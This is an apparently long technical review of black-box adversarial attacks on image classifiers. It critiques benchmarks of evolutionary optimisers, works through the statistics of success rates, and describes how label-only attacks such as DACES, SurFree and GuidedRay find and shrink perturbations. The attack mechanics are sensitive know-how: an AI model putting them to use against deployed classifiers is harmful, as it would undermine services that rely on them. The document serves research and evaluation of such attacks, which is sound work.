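The Grey Wolf optimiser ranks the population and uses the best three members as leaders. For each leader ℓ, a candidate x computes the point

ℓ − A·|C·ℓ − x|,

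and then moves to the average of its three points. C is random between 0 and 2. A is random between −a and a, where a falls steadily from 2 to 0 over the run, so the moves start out wide and end at the plain average of the leaders. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Enhanced Grey Wolf Optimizer with Elite Inheritance and Balance Search Mechanisms*, criticise this rule on two counts. It doesn't carry the best positions over to the next iteration, and it has no mechanism for balancing wide search against local search.

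A third problem comes from multiplying ℓ by C. This adds random variation proportional to the leader's distance from zero in each coordinate, so the variation disappears at the origin and the population settles there more easily than anywhere else. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 methods for this kind of bias by shifting standard test functions by a tenth of their range. The shift made Grey Wolf's errors roughly 890,000 times larger (geometric mean over 13 functions) but hardly affected differential evolution or the genetic algorithm. In an attack, the origin is the unperturbed image, which the classifier gets right, so this bias should make the attack less effective unless the objective rewards small perturbations.

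### The objective and the settings

Zarzecki and Arabas gave every optimiser the objective

L(δ) = −log p_y(x + δ) − α·‖δ‖₂²,

where p_y is the probability of the true class and the weight α sets the penalty on large perturbations. Every value of δ had to stay between −ε and ε. They used three limits (0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) and values of α from 0 to 100. The attacks were untargeted, against a VGG-style network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

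Each run had a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, which allows 250,000 queries, 25 times the standard budget. The optimisers searched all the pixel values directly, without tiles or squares, so the 250,000 queries came to 81 per variable on CIFAR-10 but fewer than two on ImageNet.

The objective's formula squares the perturbation's norm, but the published results fit the unsquared norm. At α = 100 and ε = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations had a norm of about 5.6. The penalty would then be about 560 with the unsquared norm and about 3,100 with the squared norm, and the mean objective of −579 fits the unsquared norm. For the same change per pixel, the norm also grows with √n, so a given α penalises that change seven times as heavily on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

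### Do different answers prove many local optima?

A benchmark for global optimisers needs a problem with many local optima, since a simple hill climb would otherwise be enough. To check whether attacking a classifier is such a problem, Zarzecki and Arabas ran a local search many times on the same images. The search starts from the clean image, raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time by a fixed step, and keeps each change that doesn't lower the objective. Once the classifier is wrong, the search goes back through the changed values and uses binary search to shrink each change as far as possible while keeping the image misclassified. They ran it with up to 1,000 seeds per image, although one figure caption gives 100. Different seeds produced different perturbations and objective values, which they take as evidence of many local optima.

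This test doesn't establish the conclusion, though it is plausible for a neural network. For example, if a classifier errs as soon as the changes to two pixels add up to 1, the smallest perturbation that causes an error changes both by 0.5, and no other point is a local optimum. The local search could still stop at (1, 0), (0, 1) or any point between them, depending on the order of its random choices, because it shrinks one value at a time and can't increase one to reduce the other. A stricter test would continue each run until no small change in any direction improved the objective, and only then compare the results.

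### The winner changes with the penalty

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2.

| Optimiser | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| JADE | 54.5% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SHADE | 55.8% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| SADE | 55.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 75.3% | 63.6% |
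| Grey Wolf | 10.4% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| INFO | 53.2% | 53.2% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 51.9% |

Differential evolution is best without a penalty, the genetic algorithm at α = 0.1 and 1, and Grey Wolf at α = 10 and 100. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the genetic algorithm and SHADE dominate because they combine high success rates with small perturbations. This fits the results at α = 0.1 well, but at α = 100 the genetic algorithm is second to last and SHADE is in the middle. Even at α = 0.1, SHADE does poorly under the tighter limit of ε = 0.1. It succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 61.0% for the genetic algorithm, 59.7% for plain differential evolution and 50.6% for JADE.

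With a large α, the objective rewards the optimisers almost entirely for making the perturbation smaller, and any misclassification is a by-product. Cutting the true class's probability from 90% to 10% raises the first term of the objective by 2.2, but at α = 100, shrinking a perturbation of norm 6 by only 0.4% raises the objective by slightly more. When ε already limits the perturbation and only the label counts, the penalty has no obvious purpose, so α = 0 is the natural setting.

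### Why the results without a penalty say little about search

The α = 0 results on CIFAR-10 are strange, though. Zarzecki and Arabas report when each attack first succeeded, averaged over successes. They describe this as a number of queries, but with 500 candidates per iteration the values only make sense as iterations. At α = 0, the value is exactly 1.0 with no spread wherever an optimiser succeeded at all. If the runs lasted 500 iterations, no optimiser succeeded on any more images after the first iteration.

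The objective values support the same conclusion. A penalty lowers the objective at every point except zero, so the best attainable value can't rise when α goes from 0 to 0.1. Yet for the genetic algorithm at ε = 0.2, the mean best value found rose from 1.69 to 2.63, so the search without a penalty must have stopped far short of what the same algorithm could reach.

Grey Wolf's perturbations suggest why. Uniform random noise between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of 0.58ε, and the average of three independent noise patterns has a size of 0.33ε. Grey Wolf's successful perturbations at α = 0 were almost exactly this size on both datasets. Its update gives the plain average of three leaders only in the last iteration, when a reaches zero. The match would make sense if the first iteration was also the last, so that the α = 0 runs consisted of one update to a random population. One result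 doesn't fit this inference. INFO's successes on ImageNet at ε = 0.2 took 1.1 iterations on average, so at least one of those runs lasted more than one iteration.

Whatever the cause, the first column of the table mostly compares kinds of random noise. Differential evolution, whose mutation step increases the noise to about 0.69ε, has the highest success rate, and Grey Wolf, whose averaging reduces the noise, has the lowest. The other five optimisers have perturbations of similar size and success rates within four points of each other.

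The results at α = 100 are doubtful for a different reason. At ε = 0.2, a random starting point scores about −640, yet the mean best values for differential evolution and Grey Wolf are −752 and −750. A run's best value can't be worse than the best value in its starting population. Either the column reports something other than the best values, or some optimisers were searching in the wrong direction. The second is possible because Zarzecki and Arabas call the task a minimisation in one place but treat higher values as better elsewhere. Their code should show what the column contains and which direction each optimiser searched.

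Averaging queries over successes alone also makes INFO look more efficient than it was. They call it query-efficient because nearly all its successes came in the first iteration, but at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 it failed on almost half of the CIFAR-10 images. If each iteration counts as 500 queries and each failure as 250,000, INFO averaged about 117,000 queries over all images and the genetic algorithm about 8,500.

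Even 8,500 queries is a lot for such a loose perturbation limit, and far more than the Square Attack needed in Krone and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at a much smaller ε. The networks differ, but the gap is so wide that the experiment gives no reason to use any of these seven optimisers on raw pixels for an actual attack. Zarzecki and Arabas wanted to compare optimisers and didn't include a specialised attack. Including one would have shown how much better than these optimisers an attack can do on this task.

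### How far chance can move a success rate

Zarzecki and Arabas don't state how many images they used, but all their CIFAR-10 success rates are multiples of 1/77 and all their ImageNet rates are multiples of 1/20, which implies 77 and 20 images. They report 100 runs per image. Averaging over those runs would allow steps of 1/7,700 and 1/2,000, so the rates must count each image once, either from a single run or by some rule for combining runs.

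With only 20 images, chance has a large effect on the results. On ImageNet at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the genetic algorithm and Grey Wolf each succeeded on 18 images, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. Differential evolution, JADE, SADE and SHADE each succeeded on 16, with an interval of 58% to 92%. These results are too close to rank the six optimisers, though INFO, with 10 successes, is probably worse. At ε = 0.01, no optimiser fooled the ImageNet network on any of the 20 images, but the true success rate could still be as high as 17%.

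Some of the changes of winner on CIFAR-10 could also be due to chance. Differential evolution leads by two images at α = 0, and Grey Wolf leads it by four at α = 100. The reversal between Grey Wolf and the genetic algorithm is less likely to be due to chance. The genetic algorithm leads Grey Wolf by 27 images at α = 0.1 and trails it by 12 at α = 100, and even the smaller gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

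### More seeds can't replace more images

Suppose an attack succeeds on image i with probability pᵢ, where the chance comes from the seed. An evaluator who attacks m randomly chosen images with k seeds each and averages the results gets a success rate with variance

Var(pᵢ)/m + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(mk).

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the seeds, so extra seeds shrink only the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about asking a language model each question several times. In its worked example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

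Those figures match pᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the two terms 1/(12m) and 1/(6mk). The table compares different ways of dividing 2,000 runs between images and seeds in that case.

| Images | Seeds per image | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

For a fixed number of runs, using one seed per image always gives the most accurate estimate of the average success rate. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) attributes this result to Birattari, who proved it for algorithm comparisons in general. Repeated seeds are still needed for other questions, such as how reliable an attack is on one image or whether restarting it would help.

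Attacks on robust models can depend even less on the seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack on an adversarially trained network, using 1,000 handwritten digits and ten seeds. The network's accuracy under attack was 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between seeds. Drawing a different 1,000 digits would change that accuracy by about 1.1 points, so an error bar based only on seeds would be far too narrow for a claim about digits in general.

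### Comparing attacks on the same images

Differences between images matter less when every attack faces the same ones. If A and B are the outcomes of two attacks on one image, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

Images that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for the other, so the covariance is usually positive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired analysis in general because it makes a comparison more sensitive without requiring more data.

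Suppose two attacks succeed on 80% and 75% of the same 500 images. If the results are treated as independent samples, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be chance. But if the first attack alone succeeded on 7% of the images, the second alone succeeded on 2%, and they agreed on the rest, a paired comparison has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference is clear. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 270 images with a paired comparison, or about 1,090 per attack with independent samples. If the true difference were 2 points and the attacks still disagreed on 9% of images, even a paired comparison would need about 1,750 images.

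A paired comparison requires the outcome for each image, which published success rates don't include. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 75 of 77 images and SHADE on 69. If SHADE solved neither of the two images that the genetic algorithm missed, the optimisers disagree on six images, all in the genetic algorithm's favour, and six tosses of a fair coin give a split that one-sided only 3% of the time. If SHADE solved both, they disagree on ten images, eight to two in the genetic algorithm's favour, and ten tosses give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. A file with one line per image and attack would show how many of the two SHADE solved.

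### Too few runs can pick the wrong optimiser

Comparing query counts takes more runs than comparing success rates, because a few long runs can dominate the average query count. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, measured how often small samples give misleading results. For each of 24 standard five-variable test functions, they ran 33 good configurations of CMA-ES 200 times each. They repeatedly drew a small sample from these runs, picked the configuration with the best average in the sample, and compared its average over all 200 runs with that of the true best.

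Samples of 15 runs, the number that the COCO benchmark recommends, often ranked the configurations in the wrong order on difficult functions. Samples of 50 still led to choices at least 10% worse than the best on some functions. One cause was that many configurations occasionally had a very bad run, so a configuration looked better than it was if its sample contained none. Choosing the best of 33 averages makes this worse, because it favours whichever configuration was luckiest.

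Attacks have the same problem, since every failure is a very long run. Suppose an attack fails 5% of the time within 10,000 queries and otherwise takes 200. Its true average is 690 queries if each failure counts as 10,000. But 46% of samples of 15 runs contain no failure, and in those the average is 200. An attack that always takes 400 queries has a lower true average but would look worse in almost half of the comparisons.

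Significance tests reduce such errors but don't eliminate them. For some functions, the *t*-test picked the wrong configuration in more than 5% of samples because the results were far from normally distributed. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also common, was conclusive more often but also wrong more often on the function that Vermetten and colleagues examined most closely. Because it compares ranks, its result can favour the attack that is usually faster even when rare failures make that attack's average worse.

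*Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, at least 30 and preferably 50 runs per setting, and never fewer than 10. This rule is for repeated runs on one problem. In an attack comparison with hundreds of images, each image is a separate problem, so one run on each already gives hundreds of results. The guide also recommends choosing each method's settings for the application before comparing methods, which the experiment with library defaults did not do.

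### The best of several seeds costs more queries

Evaluators often restart an attack with new seeds and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. This is a sensible way to look for a model's weak points, but k runs of Q queries can use kQ queries. If each run succeeds with probability 20%, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Someone who reports 89% at a budget of Q leaves out nine tenths of the queries the attack could use. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) also cites Birattari and Dorigo's objection that other researchers can't reproduce a best result. They accept running an algorithm N times and using the best answer if researchers treat all N runs together as the method.

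The jump from 20% to 89% also assumes that every image has the same pᵢ. In general, the success rate after k runs is

E[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

If the attack always succeeds on a fifth of the images and never on the rest, the success rate is 20% for any number of restarts k. Estimating the benefit of restarts therefore requires several seeds per image.

Restarting a real attack can help much less than the simple calculation predicts. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained digit classifier on 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. On its leaderboard, projected gradient descent with 100 steps reduced the classifier's accuracy to 92.52% in a single run and 89.62% with 50 restarts, so the share of misclassified images rose from 7.5% to 10.4%. If every image had a 7.5% chance of being misclassified in each run, 50 independent runs would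 have fooled the classifier on 98% of them. Most images must therefore have had almost no chance of being misclassified under this attack, even with 50 restarts.

The Square Attack's entry in the same contest lowered accuracy to 88.25%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached that figure with 50 runs of 20,000 queries on each image, a million in total, and counted a success if any run succeeded. Consensus-based optimisation came close to it in Roith and colleagues' test, which also allowed up to a million queries. The best entry, from August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.00%, which means only 25 fewer images were classified correctly. The contest, which closed to new entries in May 2022, set no limit on computation. Its ranking is therefore a guide to how far an attack can eventually lower accuracy, but not to which attack does best with 1,000 or 10,000 queries.

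The choice of images also affects the measured accuracy, even with the same attack and network. The attack reduced accuracy to 87.0% on 1,000 digits without restarts, but only to 88.25% on all 10,000 with 50 restarts. Restarts can't make an attack weaker, so the digits in the smaller sample were probably slightly more vulnerable. The difference of 1.25 points is about what chance would produce with 1,000 images.

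## Label-only attacks with a tuned CMA-ES, and the effect of tuning and running time

Zarzecki and Arabas ran their optimisers with library defaults and gave them access to class probabilities. DACES, a 2026 attack based on CMA-ES, uses only the predicted class, and its developers tuned it automatically. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos compared it with four other label-only attacks at their published settings. DACES had the best average result on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100 (32×32 images in 100 classes), for which they had not tuned it. It is hard to tell how much of its lead on ImageNet comes from tuning.

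### From success rates to distance curves

A label-only attack starts from a misclassified image, such as the original x plus heavy noise, and moves it towards x. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, in *SurFree* (2021), define the result after k queries as the distance of the closest success so far:

d(k, x) = min ‖qⱼ − x‖₂ over those of the first k queries qⱼ that the classifier gets wrong.

The mean or median over many images gives a curve of distance against queries. One run also gives the success rate for every perturbation limit, because the success rate at limit ε and budget Q is the share of images with d(Q, x) ≤ ε. The averaged curve alone doesn't give these success rates, and a few images on which the attack gets stuck at a large distance can dominate a mean.

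The Boundary Attack, an early label-only method, took random steps along the decision boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports median perturbations within a factor of two of the best gradient attack's, but the method needed about a million queries per image. Most later attacks estimate the direction the boundary faces by querying noisy copies of a point on it, much as NES estimates a gradient. The distance doesn't fall during these queries, so the curve of distance against queries has plateaus.

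### SurFree and budgets below 1,000 queries

SurFree spends no queries on such estimates. Let d be the distance from x to the current point, u the direction to it, and v a random direction perpendicular to u. The attack tries points of the form

z(θ) = x + d·cos θ·(u·cos θ + v·sin θ).

The candidate points lie on a circle whose diameter runs from x to the current point, and each is at distance d·cos θ from x. An angle of 30° would cut the distance by 13%. If the boundary is a straight line within this plane, its closest point to x lies on the circle, so the attack can find it by varying θ alone. The attack tries a few angles on both sides, starting with the largest. It refines the first success by binary search, and draws a new v if every angle fails.

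Maho and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 350 ImageNet images, starting every method from the same misclassified image. After 500 queries, SurFree was within a distance of 10 of the original for 44% of images. Three attacks that estimate the boundary's direction, QEBA, GeoDA and HopSkipJump, reached that distance for 32%, 25% and 13%. From about 3,750 queries onward, QEBA had a lower mean distance than SurFree, and at 10,000 queries the means were 2.09 for QEBA and 2.72 for SurFree.

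Part of SurFree's early lead came from its search space. It draws the direction v from cosine waves within 8×8 blocks, which gave a mean distance of 10.2 after 1,000 queries, compared with 17.2 for random pixel directions. When it used waves across the whole image, as QEBA and GeoDA do, SurFree led only up to about 800 queries.

### How DACES adapts CMA-ES

DACES minimises

F(z) = ‖z − x‖₂ + m if z has the right class, and ‖z − x‖₂ if it has a wrong one,

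where m is a very large penalty. It keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix and searches a 16×16 grid in three colour channels, or 768 variables, with 23 candidates per generation.

When every candidate is classified correctly, the penalty has no effect and the ranking depends only on distance, which draws the search towards the clean image and away from misclassified ones. Duwe and colleagues therefore fix the centre of the distribution at the clean image and multiply the step size by about 1.5 each generation until a candidate fools the classifier. On ResNet-50, this always took at most three generations. A version without this rule failed completely on up to three of 200 images.

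The second change saves queries. Computing a candidate's distance is free, and only its label costs a query, so DACES guesses some of the labels:

- While the population is far from the boundary, it queries only the candidate closest to the clean image and assumes that the others are also misclassified.
- Once that closest candidate has the right class, it queries the closest six.
- When at least three quarters of those six have the right class, it queries the whole population.

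A candidate further out may not have a wrong class, so some guesses will be mistaken. These mistakes have a limited effect because the six best candidates carry about 88% of the weight in the update. In a version with 21 candidates, a budget of 30,000 queries allowed 2,575 generations on average instead of 1,428, or 80% more. Almost all of the saving came from the middle stage. When Duwe and colleagues switched off parts of the attack in turn, querying the whole population every time worsened the results most, giving larger distances at nearly every budget.

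DACES is described as the first label-only attack to use CMA-ES with a full population, but Tajima and Ono (2024) had already used diagonal CMA-ES in this setting in *EvolBA*. Their attack samples around a point on the decision boundary, moves along the boundary, and then uses binary search to approach the original input. The way DACES guesses labels seems to be new.

### Four rivals and eleven networks

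The four competing attacks work as follows:

- HopSkipJump finds the boundary by binary search, estimates its direction from noisy copies, takes a step and repeats.
- CGBA makes a similar estimate and then searches along a semicircle between the boundary point and the clean image.
- The Triangle Attack draws a triangle with the clean image and the current point as two corners, and adjusts its angles to find a closer third corner.
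- The (1+1)-CMA-ES, which Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Decision Based Black Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tries one new candidate at a time.

The ImageNet test used four ordinary networks and three adversarially trained ones, with 200 images per network and 30,000 queries per image. DACES ran with ten seeds. The table gives median distances averaged over the seven networks. The last column gives the average distance over the whole run, which is the area under the distance curve divided by 30,000.

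| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 20.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| HopSkipJump | 22.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 42.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Triangle | 8.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| CGBA | 19.7 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 10.1 |

The Triangle Attack performs best at 1,000 queries and worst at 30,000. The (1+1)-CMA-ES finishes almost level with DACES, but its slow start gives it a much worse average over the run.

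CGBA is better than its place in the table suggests. At 30,000 queries it had the lowest median on three of the seven networks: VGG-16, its adversarially trained version, and a vision transformer. It also found the closest misclassified image in 530 of 1,400 cases, against 500 for DACES. Poor results on the ResNets, including a median of 11.2 on the adversarially trained ResNet-101, worsened its average. DACES is therefore the most consistent of the five attacks, though not the best on every network.

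Duwe and colleagues also combined the attacks by taking the best result for each image. Leaving DACES out of the set raised the mean distance by 57%, from 1.44 to 2.26. Most of this increase came from the adversarially trained ResNet-101, where the mean rose from 1.92 to 5.81. The 5.81 is odd because the (1+1)-CMA-ES alone had a median of 2.13 on this network, so either a few images had very large distances or the figure is wrong. On the other six networks, the mean rose by 23%.

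On CIFAR-100, DACES ranked third by average area, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, although according to the abstract it had the best average performance on both datasets. On three convolutional networks, HopSkipJump's area was between a quarter and a third of DACES's. By 30,000 queries, though, DACES had nearly caught up, with medians of 0.12 to 0.14 compared with HopSkipJump's 0.09 to 0.12.

All four rival attacks date from 2019 to 2023. Newer ones would be a harder test. For example, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents an attack that outperformed 13 others on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

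### Tuning for the whole curve

DACES has settings for the population size, step sizes, learning rates and grid size, among others. Duwe and colleagues chose them with SMAC3, an open-source tuner that models how performance depends on the settings and uses the model to propose new ones. It minimised the area under the distance curve,

A = Σᵢ qᵢ·‖δᵢ‖₂,

where step i uses qᵢ queries and the best perturbation so far is δᵢ.

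If two settings both reach a distance of 1.5, one after 5,000 queries and the other after 25,000, tuning for the final distance treats them as equal. Tuning for the area favours the faster one, because every query spent at a large distance adds to the total. Tuning for the area therefore rewards good results at every budget, but not equally. A distance of 42 over the first 1,000 queries adds as much area as a distance of 2.1 over the last 20,000. Cutting the distance from 1.6 to 1.5 over those last 20,000 queries saves only 2,000 units of area, about 1% of DACES's total over a whole run.

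SMAC3's schedule also favoured settings that made early progress. It tried many settings with 612 queries per image, gave the more promising ones 4,285, and ran only a few for the full 30,000. Consistent with this, the tuned settings beat the library defaults up to about 10,000 queries and did about equally well after that. This comparison used one seed and a version of DACES with smoother tiles.

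Tajima and Ono did the opposite, using ten images to choose the EvolBA settings that gave the smallest distance after 30,000 queries. On VGG19, EvolBA's distance was larger than HopSkipJump's at 2,000 queries (20.3 against 16.1) but slightly smaller at 30,000 (3.1 against 3.3). The order at each budget was the same on a vision transformer. The algorithms differ too much to attribute this to tuning alone, but the results are consistent with what each tuning objective would be expected to produce.

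Tuning for the whole curve can even help an attacker who cares about only one target. Ye, Doerr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Configuration of Genetic Algorithms by Tuning for Anytime Performance*, tuned a genetic algorithm on 25 test problems, either to minimise the expected running time to a final target or to maximise the area under a success curve that also counted easier targets. With three different tuners, maximising the area gave a better expected running time on 13, 12 and 9 of the problems. Settings that never reach the final target within the budget all have an infinite expected running time, so that measure can't separate those that came close from the rest, but the area can because it also counts the easier targets.

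This reason applies more to score-based attacks on robust networks, where many settings may fail on nearly every image, than to distance curves, where a final distance exists as soon as the attack has found any misclassified image.

### What a comparison with untuned rivals can show

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) states that a comparison is fair only if every method has been tuned, since otherwise the winner may be the one that received the most tuning effort. It also recommends tuning on one set of problems, then running both the default and the tuned settings on another to measure how much tuning helped and whether the gain carries over.

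Tuning DACES took many queries. Running ten seeds on each of 200 images and four networks would have taken 8,000 attacks per setting, so Duwe and colleagues gave each seed its own 20 images, which reduced this to 800. Even so, one pass through SMAC3's schedule takes about 180 million queries if no setting is dropped early. An attacker can't send that many to a commercial service and would have to tune on other networks and hope that the settings transfer.

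Duwe and colleagues do not state whether the 200 tuning images were also the 200 test images, but the tuning did not merely fit particular images. When they ran DACES on 800 further images on four networks, its area was 0.3% smaller than on the original 200.

The tuning may have been specific to ImageNet, however. For CIFAR-100, Duwe and colleagues kept the ImageNet settings but reduced the step size to a tenth and searched all the pixel values without a grid. DACES lost its lead there. Eggensperger and colleagues warn that tuned settings are specialised to the problems and the measure used for tuning, and this could be an example. But HopSkipJump may suit small images better. Tuning DACES on CIFAR-100 would show which explanation is right.

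The main weakness is still that only DACES was tuned. The experiment shows that, on ordinary ImageNet networks, tuned DACES finds smaller perturbations on average than the other four attacks as published. It doesn't show that CMA-ES is a better basis for an attack than estimating the boundary's direction. The ablation suggests that tuning explains little of the result at 30,000 queries. Below 10,000 queries, where tuning helped, the gap could shrink if the other attacks were tuned too.

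A fair comparison would give each attack the same number of tuning queries and the same area objective, and would tune on images and networks not used in the test. HopSkipJump has at least one setting worth tuning, the number of noisy copies per estimate, for which Maho and colleagues tried starting values of 10 and 100. Attacks with few settings would probably gain less from tuning, which would be a fair result, since they are easier to use on an unfamiliar model.

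### Running time as a second cost

All the attacks in the DACES comparison used 30,000 queries per image, but their running times differed by up to a factor of twelve. On one GPU, an ImageNet image took 25 seconds with DACES, 75 with CGBA, 126 with the Triangle Attack and 301 with the (1+1)-CMA-ES. A GPU classifies a batch of images much faster than the same images one by one, but the (1+1)-CMA-ES needs the result of each query before it can choose the next candidate.

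Batches also save time against a remote service that accepts parallel requests. If each reply takes a tenth of a second, 30,000 queries sent one at a time take 50 minutes, while about 2,600 generations of DACES, each sent as one batch, take a little over four minutes. A limit on requests per second would remove most of this advantage.

Which attack does best can depend on whether they are compared by query count or by running time. On the adversarially trained VGG-16, CGBA did better than DACES after the same number of queries, with a median distance of 0.95 against 1.54, but DACES was ahead at nearly every time limit. On Caltech101, another set of photographs, the (1+1)-CMA-ES led after 9,000 queries, but DACES led from 1.5 seconds onwards when the attacks were compared by running time.

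Average times can also be misleading. On CIFAR-100, DACES averaged 23.6 seconds and CGBA 23.8, so DACES was the fastest on average. But on the three convolutional networks, CGBA took 5 to 13 seconds and DACES 13 to 23. The averages are close only because CGBA was slower on the vision transformer, which takes larger images.

Running times also depend on the code. Duwe and colleagues ran HopSkipJump without a GPU, and it took 4,743 seconds per image, against 4,332 for DACES on the same hardware. Maho and colleagues' version of HopSkipJump took 4.1 seconds for 1,000 queries, which would be about two minutes for 30,000. Their network was smaller and their hardware different, but running times that differ nearly fortyfold for the same attack are a poor measure of the algorithm itself.

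In this case, SurFree did better than HopSkipJump on running time as well as on queries. It needed 7.8 seconds for 1,000 queries, and HopSkipJump could have made about 1,900 in the same time. SurFree was within a distance of 10 on 57% of images after 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJump had reached 40% after 2,000.

### How much the starting point matters

Label-only attacks usually find a starting point and then refine it, as *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes. If each attack uses its own starting method, a comparison measures both stages together. Maho and colleagues avoided this by giving every attack the same starting point, but Duwe and colleagues did not.

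Tajima and Ono compared starting the search from random noise with starting it from the original image, its fine detail replaced by that of a fractal. On Inception-v3, with 50 images, the mean distance after 2,000 queries was 21.5 with the noise start and 12.2 with the fractal start. After 30,000 queries, it was 1.85 with either. A better start therefore matters most at small budgets, provided that the search can recover from a poor one.

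In targeted attacks, the search may never find a starting point. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this case under an ℓ∞ limit. Its attack gives every pixel value a sign, moves them all by the same amount r, and looks for the signs that reach the target class at the smallest r. To find a first set of signs, the attacker alters an image of the target class by rotation, cropping, noise or a change of colour, and records the signs of the difference between the altered image and the image under attack. Each candidate set takes one query to test. The attack then flips blocks of signs, large ones first, and keeps each flip that reduces r.

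The refinement stage comes from RayS, an older attack that starts with every sign positive. Yuan and colleagues could therefore change the start and the refinement separately. The table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 images per dataset at ε = 0.03.

| Start | Refinement | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive (RayS) | Ordered blocks | 14.1% | 38.9% | 3.0% |
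| From a target-class image (GuidedRay) | Ordered blocks | 31.3% | 81.0% | 30.4% |
| From a target-class image | Random blocks | 14.9% | 69.5% | 23.2% |

At 5,000 queries, the better start added 42 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100, nearly four times as much as the better refinement. At 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the better start added 17 points and the better refinement added 16. Yuan and colleagues did not test random blocks with the all-positive start, so it is unclear whether the two improvements depend on each other.

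RayS failed mainly because it often couldn't find a starting sign vector that reached the target class. Even with 10,000 queries, it found one for only 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 13.5% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 90.6% and 41.2% for GuidedRay. On ImageNet, RayS found none, while GuidedRay found one in 42.0% of cases.

GuidedRay also has an image of the target class, which RayS lacks. To check how much of GuidedRay's gain this explains, Yuan and colleagues gave RayS one set of signs from the same image. On CIFAR-100 this helped only a little, so most of the gain comes from trying many varied candidates.

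In untargeted attacks, almost any starting point works. On ImageNet at the same limit, GuidedRay and RayS both succeeded on 67.6% of images within 1,000 queries.

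## Benchmark suites and the normalisation of scores

Most of the comparisons so far tested a handful of attacks on a few networks. A benchmark suite runs many more attacks on the same images, with the same limits and budgets, and must then reduce thousands of results to a ranking. Several common ranking methods make an attack's position depend on which other attacks were included.

### BlackboxBench

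BlackboxBench includes 29 query attacks. The 16 score-based attacks include NES, bandits, SimBA, Parsimonious, SignHunter and the Square Attack, and the 13 label-only attacks include the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, RayS and the Triangle Attack. Zheng and colleagues ran most of them as untargeted and targeted attacks, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. On ImageNet they used 1,000 images, one per class, and eight networks, three of them adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10 they used all 10,000 test images and six networks, two of them adversarially trained.

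The main ImageNet results are for an ordinary ResNet-50, with perturbation limits of 0.03 under ℓ∞ and 3 under ℓ2. Untargeted attacks had 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks had 100,000, because most methods would not have succeeded in a targeted attack on a single image with only 10,000.

MCG ranked first among the score-based methods, with PRGF close behind. CISA ranked first among the label-only methods. All three guide their queries to the target with a substitute model, a second classifier that the attacker holds and can differentiate. This gives them information that a pure derivative-free optimiser lacks, so their lead is not evidence of a better search method. Among the attacks without a substitute, the Square Attack was the best score-based random search, SignHunter the best score-based gradient estimator, and RayS the best label-only random search.

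The substitute helped mainly by saving queries. When Zheng and colleagues varied the perturbation limit ε in untargeted attacks, MCG and the Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images at the smallest limit, 1/255, and Parsimonious on 27%. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. The attacks with a substitute did better between these two limits, and their success rates rose fastest as the number of queries grew.

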